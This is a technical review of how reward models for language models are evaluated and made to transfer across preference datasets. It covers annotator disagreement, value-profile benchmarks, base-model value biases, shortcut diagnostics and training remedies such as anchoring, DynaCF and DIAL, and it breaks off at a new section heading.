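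Reviewers agreed well on the assignments (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83), but some of the assignments are odd. "Helpfulness" counts towards inclusivity and accountability, while "transparency" counts towards safety but not transparency. Fairness and transparency have identical totals, apparently because the same values count towards both.

None of this explains how the preference pairs also called RAIL were made. Le and colleagues say only that the pairs reflect "multidimensional responsible-AI criteria". The labels may follow a company's written principles, but they do not show whose values those are. A reward model trained on Anthropic Harmless also scored 90% on RAIL, which would be unlikely if many of the pairs depended on contested values. RAIL is better treated as another harmlessness dataset.

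### Scoring a model when people disagree

Suppose 50 religious and 50 secular annotators judge the same set of pairs. Each pair contains a religious reply and a secular one, and every annotator prefers the reply that matches their own outlook. A reward model that sees only the prompt and the response has to give everyone the same ranking. If it puts the religious reply first in a share x of the pairs, then

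accuracy for religious annotators = x

accuracy for secular annotators = 1 − x

pooled accuracy = ½x + ½(1 − x) = 50%

Every reward model scores 50% on this dataset, including one trained on it. A model given each annotator's outlook could score 100%.

On any one pair, the best possible accuracy is the share of annotators on the larger side, such as 80% for an 80–20 split. Averaging this figure over all the pairs gives the single-ranking limit. If two equal groups agree on 60% of pairs and hold opposite preferences on the other 40%, the limit is

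0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%

A reward model can reach this limit by scoring 80% with each group, or by scoring 100% with one and 60% with the other. Both give the same pooled score, so developers need to report each group's score separately. The pooled score is even less informative when one group is larger. With a 70–30 split, a model does best on the contested pairs by always picking the majority's choice, so it scores 70% on those pairs overall and 0% with the minority.

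The calculation is slightly different when people pick a favourite from four responses, as in Community Alignment. Each choice produces three pairs, in which the favourite beats each of the others. Suppose ten people divide 4, 3, 2 and 1 between responses A, B, C and D. The best single ranking is A, B, C, D. It gets all three pairs right for each person who chose A, two for B, one for C and none for D, so its accuracy is

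(4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 30 = 20/30 = 67%

Estimating the limit on accuracy from a few votes makes it look too high. If ten people each choose at random between two responses, the more popular response will get about 62% of the votes on average, even though no ranking can predict more than 50% of new votes on average. To avoid this, a developer can use half of the annotators to find the majority choice and the other half to measure how often it matches their votes.

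The full procedure has four steps.

1. Calculate accuracy for each annotator and average over annotators, so that the most active people do not dominate the result.
2. Report accuracy for groups chosen before looking at the results, including the group with the lowest score.
3. On prompts with several judges, compare the reward model with the single-ranking limit.
4. Add a description of each annotator's values to the prompt and measure accuracy again.

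Scores for individual annotators are very noisy. The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard errors are about 10.5 and 5.6 percentage points, so most differences between two people's scores mean little. One remedy is partial pooling, which moves each person's estimate towards the overall average, usually furthest for people with little data. *PEBS* (2026) uses this method to adjust a reward model's scores for individual annotators.

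Accuracy also doesn't measure how well a reward model predicts disagreement between people. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to predict the share of people who prefer each response, using measures such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). On a pair that splits people 50–50, a prediction of 50% has an average Brier score of 0.25 against individual votes, while a prediction of 95% for either response scores about 0.45. The Brier score therefore penalises false confidence, even though both predictions have an accuracy of 50%.

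*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that an ordinary reward model responds to disagreement by moving the two scores closer together. A Bradley–Terry model gives two responses the same score when two groups firmly disagree about them, and also when nobody can tell them apart. Even if the model predicts the split between annotators perfectly, the annotators' records are needed to distinguish these cases.

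### Telling the reward model what a user values

To serve two groups with opposite preferences, a reward model has to change its ranking depending on the user. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether reward models can do this.

They selected 18 contrasting sets of answers from about 94,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and turned each set into roughly 200 plain statements about the person's values. They created 288 imaginary users by pairing each set with 16 sets of style preferences, for responses that were long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold.

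For each of 24 questions from PRISM, such as whether family is important, GPT-4o wrote two answers expressing opposite values and then rewrote them in different styles. Each user judged six kinds of pair for every question and each of the four style features, which makes

288 × 24 × 4 × 6 = 165,888 comparisons

In four of the six kinds, the correct answer was the one that fitted the user's values. In the other two, both answers took the same position, and the correct one had the user's preferred style.

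Ghate and colleagues tested four chat models acting as judges and two Skywork reward models. Given a user's full profile, even the best model chose correctly no more than about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. This is partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only questions on which GPT-4.1 had made every choice correctly when given just those statements. Still, the results suggest that the models could apply a value once pointed to it, but had more trouble picking it out of 200 statements.

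Without a profile, all six models leaned towards secular answers, such as ones treating God as unimportant or showing little national pride. They differed more on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people. Most also favoured long answers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured short ones.

The models favoured style over values. When one answer matched the profile's values and the other matched its style, and nothing in the prompt gave either priority, the models preferred the answer with the matching style by 33 percentage points on average. The profiles contained far more statements about values than about style, so Ghate and colleagues repeated the test with four of each, and the models still favoured style. A reward model could therefore do well with a group of users by matching their preferred style without accounting for their values.

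The results are less precise than the large number of comparisons suggests, because all the comparisons come from 24 questions. The benchmark also assumes that people choose the answer that fits their stated values. But in PRISM, the qualities participants called important in the survey were only weakly related to the ones they later gave as reasons for their choices, so a reward model that followed every profile perfectly might still predict real people's choices badly.

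### Matching the response to the request

The *RMGAP* benchmark (Zhou and Li, May 2026) puts the preference in the user's request instead of a separate profile. Its 1,097 items cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each item has four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model compared the four and wrote a request to suit each one. In one item, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits a short, formal response, while a request for an explanation to use with teenagers suits a long, casual one. Every request also has two paraphrases.

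Because each response is the right one for a different request, a reward model that always ranks the four responses the same way scores 50% on pairs and 25% at picking the best of four. This extends the example of two opposed groups to four. Higher scores show that the model is responding to the request.

The table shows four of the 24 reward models. Consistency is the share of requests for which a model ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings.

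| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 67.99% | 46.62% | not listed here |
| Qwen2.5-7B, asked to rank all four | 58.23% | 36.84% | 1.64% |

A large chat model told to write out a ranking got the best result on the four-way choice, 49.27%. It scored only slightly higher than a specialised reward model a fraction of its size, and its ranking changed far more often when the wording changed. An average over many prompts hides this instability, so paraphrases are worth adding to any test in which the prompt describes the user.

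RMGAP measures how well reward models adapt to requests for different writing styles, and it has little to do with moral or political values. Language models wrote all the responses and the tailored requests, and real users may express their preferences less clearly. The reward models' low scores show that they often miss what a user asked for, which would also limit attempts to steer them by stated values.

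### Values that come from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the choice of base model affects a reward model's values even when the preference data are identical.

Researchers took ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then looked up the ranks of 263 words that psychologists had classified as expressing agency (individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills") or communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends").

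Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the half of the questions that asked about the worst thing ever. The reversal is important because a model that simply gave "love" high scores would have ranked it highly for both kinds of question.

The difference was moderate (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, or less than half a standard deviation) and only relative, since both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

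To trace the difference to the base models, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to each one-word answer. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, its score is

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The difference in log probabilities shows what a reward model would have to favour to turn Gemma into Llama. Multiplying it by the word's average probability across the two models stops words that neither model is likely to produce from dominating the score. A word with a probability of 40% in Gemma and 10% in Llama would score 0.25 × (log 0.10 − log 0.40), or about −0.35. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token, at 0.50, and "Love" had nearly the lowest, at −0.39. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between models of different sizes from the two families.

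Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. When they trained on Skywork's 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few checkpoints, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without ever closing.

They then varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, using another collection, and concluded that offsetting the difference takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. But models built on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma-based ones did, still differed from the other two families after training on 100,000 pairs. One pair of publicly available reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their developers had used a training method that preserves more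 of the base model.

One-word answers are very different from ordinary chatbot responses, so the results do not show how many realistic preference pairs a reward model would get wrong because of its base model. Developers can measure this by training reward models from two different base models on the same preference data and comparing their accuracy for each group of annotators. If accuracy for a group depends heavily on the base model, the preference data alone cannot explain low accuracy for that group.

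### What a low score means

Researchers interpret low scores on values datasets in three ways. Ghate and colleagues attribute their results mainly to shortcomings in the reward models, which have built-in leanings and adapt poorly to users. If they are right, better training should raise the score.

Another possibility is that the source and target annotators want different things. In PRISM, the ranking of the 21 language models changed with the participants' location. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall. Different topics could explain some of these changes, but people also disagreed when they raised the same topic. Kirk and colleagues found that seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked nearly identical questions about whether God exists, but their preferences still differed. A reward model that matches one population's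 preferences will score lower when tested on another's.

*PEBS* supports a third reading, that the pooled label is at fault. It argues that training on pooled choices fits an average annotator who matches no real person. In related evidence from PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that even the language model most popular with the US sample would be chosen from a set of four only 45% of the time.

These readings predict different results, as the table shows.

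| Check | The model failed to learn | The populations differ | Opposed groups share one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the score with the single-ranking limit | Well below it | Well below it | Close to it |
| Train the same kind of model on the target | Much higher score | Much higher score | Score stays low |
| Ask people like the source annotators to relabel target pairs | Model disagrees with them too | Model agrees with them | They may also be divided |

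Relabelling is the most useful check for telling a difference between populations from a failure to learn. A few hundred pairs would be enough to detect a large effect. The annotators should follow the source dataset's instructions, because a change in instructions could look like a difference in values.

A group's low score can also come from differences in topic or recruitment. For example, Verhoeven and colleagues found low scores for less educated users in Community Alignment, which may be because those users were recruited in a separate wave. Comparing groups on the same prompts and responses removes differences in topic, and comparing people within each wave would help control for recruitment.

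Some apparent disagreement may come from people who have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking annotators the same question again after a delay, with different wording, or with the responses in a different order. Suppose people split 50–50 on a pair of responses. If two groups hold firm and opposite views, nearly everyone will make the same choice the second time, but if everyone is guessing, only about half will. In both cases, a reward model that ranks the responses the same way for everyone can match at most 50% of choices. Giving it information about each person's values can help only in the first case.

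Accuracy by group shows whose preferences a reward model reflects, but even when populations really differ, developers still have to decide which preferences the model should follow. Kirk and colleagues point out that people sometimes prefer things that may harm them, such as chatbots that seem human, and that one person's preferences can conflict with another's interests.

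## Finding out why transfer failed and what to change in training

A reward model that scores badly on a new dataset may be misjudging unfamiliar requests or unfamiliar writing, or the new annotators may have followed different instructions. Public datasets usually differ in all these ways at once, so a low transfer score alone doesn't show which difference caused it. Le and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude from their transfer scores. The remedy depends on the cause. More varied training responses may help a model that misjudges unfamiliar writing, but not one whose training labels followed different instructions from the new dataset's.

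### Changing one thing at a time

Each test item has a prompt, two responses and a label. A developer can vary one of these, keep the rest as similar as possible, and see whether the score changes.

| Check | What changes | What stays the same | Cause it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match lengths | Which pairs count towards the score | Prompts, responses and labels | How often the longer response wins |
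| Paraphrase prompts | The wording of the request | Its meaning, the responses and the labels | Sensitivity to wording |
| Relabel under the source's instructions | The labels | Prompts and responses | The annotation policy |
| Regenerate responses with the source's models | The responses, which then need labels | Prompts and instructions | Unfamiliar writing |

Matching lengths is the cheapest check, because it needs no new text or labels. The developer drops pairs at random until the longer response wins exactly half of those that remain. Take the imaginary reward model from earlier, which is right on 85% of pairs when the longer response won and 55% when the shorter one won. It scored 72.7% with Anthropic Helpful's mix of lengths and 65.2% with RAIL's. On balanced samples it would score

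0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 55% = 70%

on both, so length would account for the whole difference. The same method works for anything a program can detect, such as bullet points or refusals.

For the paraphrasing check, a language model rewrites each prompt without changing its meaning, so the old labels should still apply. If the reward model then reverses many of its preferences, it is reacting to the wording. This may be common, since one of the best reward models on the RMGAP benchmark ranked four responses in the same order under all three wordings for only 58% of requests. The developer should paraphrase some source prompts too. If preferences change just as often there, sensitivity to wording is a general weakness and doesn't explain the poor transfer.

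Testing whether a reward model has trouble with new topics requires new prompts rather than paraphrases, with the same people judging the responses. Lin and colleagues did this with summaries of Reddit posts and news articles.

Relabelling isolates the effect of the annotation policy only if the same kind of people apply both sets of instructions, because new annotators would disagree with some of the original labels even under the original instructions. A developer can recruit one group of annotators, randomly give half of them the source's instructions and half the target's, and have everyone judge the same pairs. If the reward model agreed with 72% of the labels made under the source's instructions and 62% of those made under the target's, the difference in instructions would account for about ten percentage points of lost agreement.

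To test whether unfamiliar writing caused the failure, the developer has the source dataset's language models answer the target prompts, and annotators label the new pairs under the target's instructions. If those models are no longer available, the developer can instead collect new responses to the source prompts, as Lin and colleagues did in their test on UltraFeedback.

New responses can also make the pairs easier or harder for every reward model, so the developer should also score the model trained on the target's own data and compare the transfer gaps before and after regeneration. If regeneration raises the source model's accuracy from 61% to 69% and the target-trained model's from 73% to 80%, the gap has shrunk only from 12 points to 11, so most of the source model's gain comes from easier pairs.

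The separate effects may not add up to the whole gap. For example, an instruction to prefer short answers matters little if all the responses are about the same length, so changing the instructions and the responses together may have a larger effect than the separate checks suggest.

### How well the training pairs cover the test pairs

These checks explain a failure after it has happened. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (February 2026) offers a theory of when to expect one. It argues that a reward model generalises well when the true reward separates good responses from bad ones by a large margin and the training comparisons cover the kinds of comparison in the test set.

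The margin is the difference between two responses' true rewards. A reward model ranks a pair correctly as long as its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin itself. If the margin is 2 and the estimate is off by 1.5, the estimate is still at least 0.5, so the ranking is correct. The same error could reverse the ranking of a pair whose margin is 1.

Coverage is harder to define, and the researchers measure it with a quantity they call connectivity. Take any two reward models, f and g, of the type being trained. For a pair of responses, let Δf be the difference between the scores that f gives them, and Δg the difference between the scores that g gives them. Then

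connectivity = the minimum over all f and g of [average (Δf − Δg)² on training pairs ÷ average (Δf − Δg)² on test pairs]

If two reward models agree on every training pair but disagree on the test pairs, you can't tell from the training data which is right, and connectivity is zero.

Sports leagues have the same problem. If teams in two leagues never play each other, adding 10 points to the rating of every team in one league doesn't change the predictions for any matches played, but it changes the prediction for every match between the leagues. A few matches between the leagues would raise connectivity above zero.

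For a reward model that adds up weighted features, connectivity is calculated by comparing how much those features vary in the training pairs and in the test pairs. Suppose the only features are length and accuracy, which vary independently. In the training pairs, the average squared difference between the responses is 4 for length and 0.01 for accuracy. In the test pairs, both are 1. The training-to-test ratios are 4 and 0.01, and connectivity is the smaller one, 0.01. The model would learn a lot from this training data about how people weigh length, but very little about how they weigh accuracy.

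The two conditions combine in a guarantee that holds with high probability for every positive k:

accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k − C ÷ (k² × connectivity)

C decreases with the size of the training set and increases with the complexity of the type of reward model. Halving connectivity doubles the amount subtracted. But the result is only a lower limit on accuracy, and it can't be used to predict a score because in practice nobody knows C or the true margins.

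The researchers checked the theory in simulations where they knew the true reward. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Connectivity was lowest when the rejected responses were either very easy or very hard to tell from the good ones. Redesigning the comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

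They then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested every model on UltraFeedback. Each model was a single linear layer on a frozen Llama-3.1-8B. They relabeled the test pairs with a Skywork reward model. The table gives averages over five seeds.

| Trained on | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
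| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP transferred best despite having the smallest margins, and it had the highest connectivity. The researchers point out that HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, while UltraFeedback covers a broader range of requests. They attribute UltraFeedback's win over SHP to its larger margins.

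This is weak support for the theory, because two factors can explain almost any ordering of four datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF also scored slightly higher than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of the connectivity and a smaller margin. The margins in the table are those the models learned, so they depend on the scale of the models' scores and may differ from the true margins.

The connectivity figures also have a problem. By the paper's definition, connectivity is 1 when the training and test pairs come from the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's connectivity with its own test set came out at about 0.0009, lower than SHP's. Part of the discrepancy is probably because Llama represents each response with 4,096 numbers, and estimating the worst case over so many dimensions from a limited sample pushes the result down. Until someone shows that the estimate comes out near 1 on matching data,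 it is safer to use connectivity only for rough comparisons between datasets.

The guarantee also assumes that the training data and the test share the same true reward. It covers differences in prompts and responses, but not differences in annotators' preferences. A reward model could therefore learn the wrong preferences from a dataset that has excellent connectivity with the target.

For prompts and responses, though, developers can calculate connectivity without preference labels from the target. A developer with several candidate training sets and some unlabelled pairs from the intended product could therefore drop the candidates with very low connectivity before paying for annotation.

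### A shortcut exposed by removing the images

The best way to confirm a suspected shortcut is to remove the information the reward model should be using. If its accuracy barely falls, it was relying on something else. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) did this with reward models that judge answers to questions about images.

They trained a reward model from the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 on each of three preference datasets, VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. They then tested each model on all three, which gave a train–test matrix like the ones for text. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on held-out data from the training dataset and 68.1% on the other datasets. The gap was largest for the model trained on POVID, which scored 100% on POVID's test set but as little as 47.8%, worse than guessing, elsewhere.

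Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the images removed.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

On held-out examples from their own datasets, the text-only models were almost as accurate as the models that saw the images, although the questions were about the images. The text-only models did badly on the other two datasets. The text therefore contained patterns that predicted the labels within each dataset but did not hold in the others.

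When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets for length, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly, even though the longer answer had won 68% of the time in RLHF-V and only 32% in POVID. Individual examples from POVID suggested a better explanation than length. Its makers had produced the rejected answers by inserting errors into correct ones, which often added descriptive details that the question had not asked for. A reward model could learn to penalize such details without using the image.

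To see how much the ordinary models depended on text, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set into pairs that the text-only model got right and pairs it got wrong. The ordinary models were, on average, 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. Part of this difference would appear with any two similar reward models, because both will tend to fail on hard or mislabelled pairs. Splitting the pairs by the errors of a second ordinary model would show how large that part is.

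Their remedy is to train the two models side by side and give each pair a weight in the ordinary model's loss:

weight = text-only loss ÷ (text-only loss + ordinary loss)

A pair with a text-only loss of 0.05 and an ordinary loss of 0.20 gets a weight of 0.2, while a pair with losses of 1.2 and 0.3 gets 0.8, so training concentrates on pairs that need the image. Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. Held-out accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2%, so a developer choosing by that measure would have picked the method that transferred worse.

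The method requires part of the input to be removable. For a text reward model, the developer could remove the prompt and train on the responses alone. If this model nearly matches the full one on held-out data, the labels are largely predictable without the prompt.

### Choosing a type of reward model that transfers better

Sometimes the simplest remedy is a different kind of reward model. A language model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) supplies an implicit reward, which depends on how much likelier training made a response:

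reward = β × log(probability after training ÷ probability before training)

Here β is a constant chosen by the developer. An explicit reward model has a separate output layer that produces the score.

In 2024, Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and a set of Chatbot Arena votes, using three base models and three seeds. They tested each model on its own held-out split and on five other datasets. The explicit model beat the implicit one in 52% of comparisons on the held-out splits, about what chance would give, and in more than 90% of comparisons on the other datasets. Under distribution shift, the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most. Explicit models also did better when the researchers changed only the prompts or only the responses, so the difference does not depend on a change in annotators.

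The implicit reward sometimes did better than the explicit model. When Lin and colleagues trained the smallest base model on the Arena votes, the implicit reward was about a point better on both UltraFeedback and Nectar, another set of AI-labelled chat responses.

Later work has supported the general finding. The *HAF-RM* experiments, also from 2024, showed a similar reversal between held-out and transfer accuracy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) attributed the problem to a heavier reliance on superficial cues in the wording. This is plausible because the implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular words, so rephrasing an answer without changing its meaning can still change its reward. The 2025 paper also challenged the idea that implicit rewards transfer badly because writing a good answer is harder than recognising one.

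### Keeping what the base model already knows

An explicit reward model's output layer starts with random weights, and early training can distort the base model's internal representations to fit that layer. The base model learned those representations from a huge variety of text, so distorting them may hurt performance most on unfamiliar data.

An early remedy was the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), from Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. GRM keeps the layer that the base model uses to generate text and trains both output layers together:

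total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

The simplest version of the text-generation loss is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the chosen response. To keep that probability high, the model has to preserve the representations it uses to generate text.

Yang and colleagues trained models from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on up to 400,000 pairs from a mixture of preference data. GRM raised held-out accuracy only from 72.1% to 73.2%, but raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, from 73.4% to 79.8%. Accuracy on human judgements of answers to MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, rose from 71.2% to 73.4%. Freezing the base model gave the worst results on all three tests, so the representations needed to change somewhat.

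GRM's advantage has not held up well elsewhere. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, used this kind of regularisation as a baseline in 15 accuracy tests across changes in language, style and amount of data. It beat plain training in three, tied in two and did worse in ten, though it helped in a separate test on student essays.

Le and colleagues' own remedy, representation anchoring, restricts the representations directly. During training, a frozen copy of the base model reads the same responses, and the loss includes a penalty for moving away from it:

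total loss = preference loss + λ × drift

drift = average over response tokens of ‖h − h₀‖² ÷ d

For each token, h is the list of d numbers in the final layer of the model being trained, and h₀ is the corresponding list from the frozen copy. The penalty adds up the drift of h from h₀ for both responses. The frozen copy is needed only during training, where it adds about 14% to the running time.

Le and colleagues compared anchoring with simpler ways of limiting how much a model changes. The table shows by how much each Llama student outscored the weak model whose HelpSteer3 labels it was trained on.

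| Training method | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Reducing the trained changes by a quarter | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Stopping early | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| A smaller set of added weights | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| Penalising changes to the weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Anchoring | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every method improved on plain training for both targets, so part of anchoring's gain comes from changing the model less. On UltraFeedback, penalising changes to the weights did better than anchoring. The comparison on Anthropic Helpful slightly exaggerates anchoring's lead, because two other strengths of the weight penalty gained 5.63 and 6.16 points there, though anchoring was still ahead of both.

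Too much anchoring also hurts. Of the three values of λ tested, the smallest worked best, and the model whose representations stayed closest to the original did not perform best.

Le and colleagues used linear probes to test whether anchoring preserved information relevant to preferences. They froze each trained reward model and fitted a linear scorer to its representations, using HelpSteer3's gold labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the probe scored 59.95% with the anchored model's representations and 55.06% with the plain model's. On UltraFeedback, the difference was less than a point. Anchoring therefore kept information that a linear scorer could use, although both Anthropic Helpful scores are far below that dataset's target ceiling of 72.64%.

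The improvements in the table are all relative to training on a weak model's labels. The anchored student scored 61.15% on Anthropic Helpful, close to the 60.98% scored by an ordinary strong model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels. Anchoring made up for the weak labels but did little to reduce the part of the gap that comes from using a different dataset. Le and colleagues did not test anchoring on gold labels, so it may not help a developer who already has good ones.

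Anchoring also failed in one case. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.82% on Anthropic Helpful with anchoring, compared with 59.39% without it and 59.43% for the weak teacher. Changing the anchoring strength or the anchored layer did not fix this, and neither did stopping early or training fewer weights.

Transfer may have failed because the annotation policies for HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful conflict. Even the large Qwen model trained on gold labels scored only 58.40%, about a point below the much smaller teacher, so better HelpSteer3 labels did not help. But a student trained with SEAM, which draws on the strong model's own reasoning, reached 67.63%. The strong model apparently contained useful knowledge about these pairs that HelpSteer3's preferences did not bring out. Relabelling some Anthropic Helpful pairs under HelpSteer3's instructions would test whether the policies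 conflict.

### Giving less weight to shortcut-dependent pairs

If the checks point to length or formatting, a developer can reduce the influence of training pairs that teach those shortcuts. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, do this with counterfactual versions of the chosen response. Simple rules change its formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping the content. If the reward model's preference depends on those surface features, its margin over the rejected response will shift or reverse. The method turns this into a weight for each pair:

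sensitivity = average change in the margin + penalty × share of versions that reverse the ranking

weight = the larger of 0.1 and (1 − sensitivity)

Suppose the chosen response originally leads by 1.5 and the edited version leads by 1.1. The sensitivity is 0.4 and the weight is 0.6. If the edited version instead loses by 0.2, the margin has changed by 1.7, so the pair gets the minimum weight of 0.1.

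The researchers trained reward models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on three benchmarks. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, DynaCF raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.0% to 73.1%. The largest gain was on RM-Bench's hardest items, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Accuracy on those items rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is still no better than guessing. The benefit was smaller with an 8-billion-parameter model, whose RewardBench 2 score rose from 67.9% to 68.0%.

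The weights have to be updated during training. When the researchers calculated them only once, before training began, accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4%, below the score for ordinary training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts, so its sensitivity is a poor predictor of which pairs will cause it to learn them.

These results come from benchmarks, one of which tests resistance to style. They do not show whether DynaCF improves agreement with independently collected human preferences. The people who gave those preferences may care partly about formatting and tone, in which case the method would discard some real preferences along with the shortcuts.

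*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) adds a penalty to the loss for any correlation, within each batch of training data, between the reward and shortcut features that the developer has named in advance. This can handle length, tone and flattery together, but not a pattern that nobody has thought to list, such as POVID's unrequested details. The method is called PRISM but is unrelated to the PRISM dataset.

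### Learning from unlabelled target data

Developers often have plenty of prompts and responses from the target setting but no preference labels for them. Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, uses this unlabelled text by adding a second output layer, called a critic, which learns to give source and target text different scores. The base model learns to make that difference as small as possible, while the reward layer learns from the source's preference labels. If training succeeds, the critic can no longer distinguish the two kinds of text, and what the reward layer learned on the source should apply to the target too.

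The method rests on a bound:

target error ≤ source error + (K ÷ 2) × distance between source and target

K limits how sharply the reward can change between similar inputs. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Training is meant to reduce both terms on the right.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL in four settings, starting from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

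| Source and target | Measure | Plain training | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit answers to Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | Accuracy | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
| Reddit answers rewritten formally to the originals | Accuracy | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | Accuracy | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.00 |
| Fragments of student arguments to whole essays | Rank correlation with human scores | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

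DIAL did well in the first three settings, matching the target ceiling for translated text. But in each, the source and target preferences came from the same dataset, so the annotation policy never changed. The essay setting is closer to a test on an independent dataset, and DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap there. GRM-style regularisation did slightly better on the same measure, at 0.562.

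DIAL can also match the wrong responses, because it makes the source and target look alike overall but doesn't ensure that good target responses line up with good source responses. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a task where the model must pick the odd one out. If the source examples contain a vegetable among fruit and the target examples a fruit among vegetables, the model could align the two datasets while learning a rule that works only on the source. A similar mismatch could occur between Anthropic Helpful, where the longer response usually wins, and RAIL, where it usually loses.

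DIAL trains on prompts and responses from the target, so its score on that target is no longer a transfer accuracy, and testing transfer requires another dataset. The same is true, though less obviously, when a developer tries several remedies and keeps the one that scores best on a target.

### Scoring several qualities separately

None of these methods can help much if the source and target annotators wanted different things, but scoring separate qualities might. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues train one model to produce both the usual single reward, learned from preference pairs, and predicted ratings of several attributes of a response.

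Both outputs use the same internal representations, so training one affects the other. Learning to predict attributes makes the single reward harder to exploit on unfamiliar data, because the shared representations have to capture why a response is good as well as which one was preferred. Training on preference pairs also improves the attribute scores. Zhang and colleagues report that training on both let a 7-billion-parameter model outperform one with 70 billion.

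Attribute ratings are expensive to collect, and reliable ones are scarce. A model trained only on these ratings often scores responses inaccurately, and combining its scores with an ordinary reward can lower overall performance. Joint training is meant to fix this, but it still needs some responses with reliable ratings for each attribute.

Separate scores could also help when annotation policy changes. Suppose response A scores 4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and response B scores 2 and 4. If the source's annotators gave helpfulness 80% of the weight, A wins by 3.4 to 2.4. If the target's annotators gave safety 80%, B wins by 3.6 to 1.6. Estimating the new weights should take far fewer target labels than training a new reward model. This works only if the attributes include whatever the target's annotators cared about.

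## Checking whether transfer accuracy predicts the trained model's quality

Reward models exist to train or steer a policy, but transfer tests don't directly measure that policy's quality. A reward model could agree with people on every public dataset and still produce a bad chatbot. Training a policy and examining the result is a more direct test, but it takes far more compute. If the policy turns out badly, the developer can't tell whether the reward model or the training process was at fault. Transfer accuracy is worth measuring if it predicts the policy's quality well enough to avoid most of those training runs.

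### Testing reward models against a known true reward

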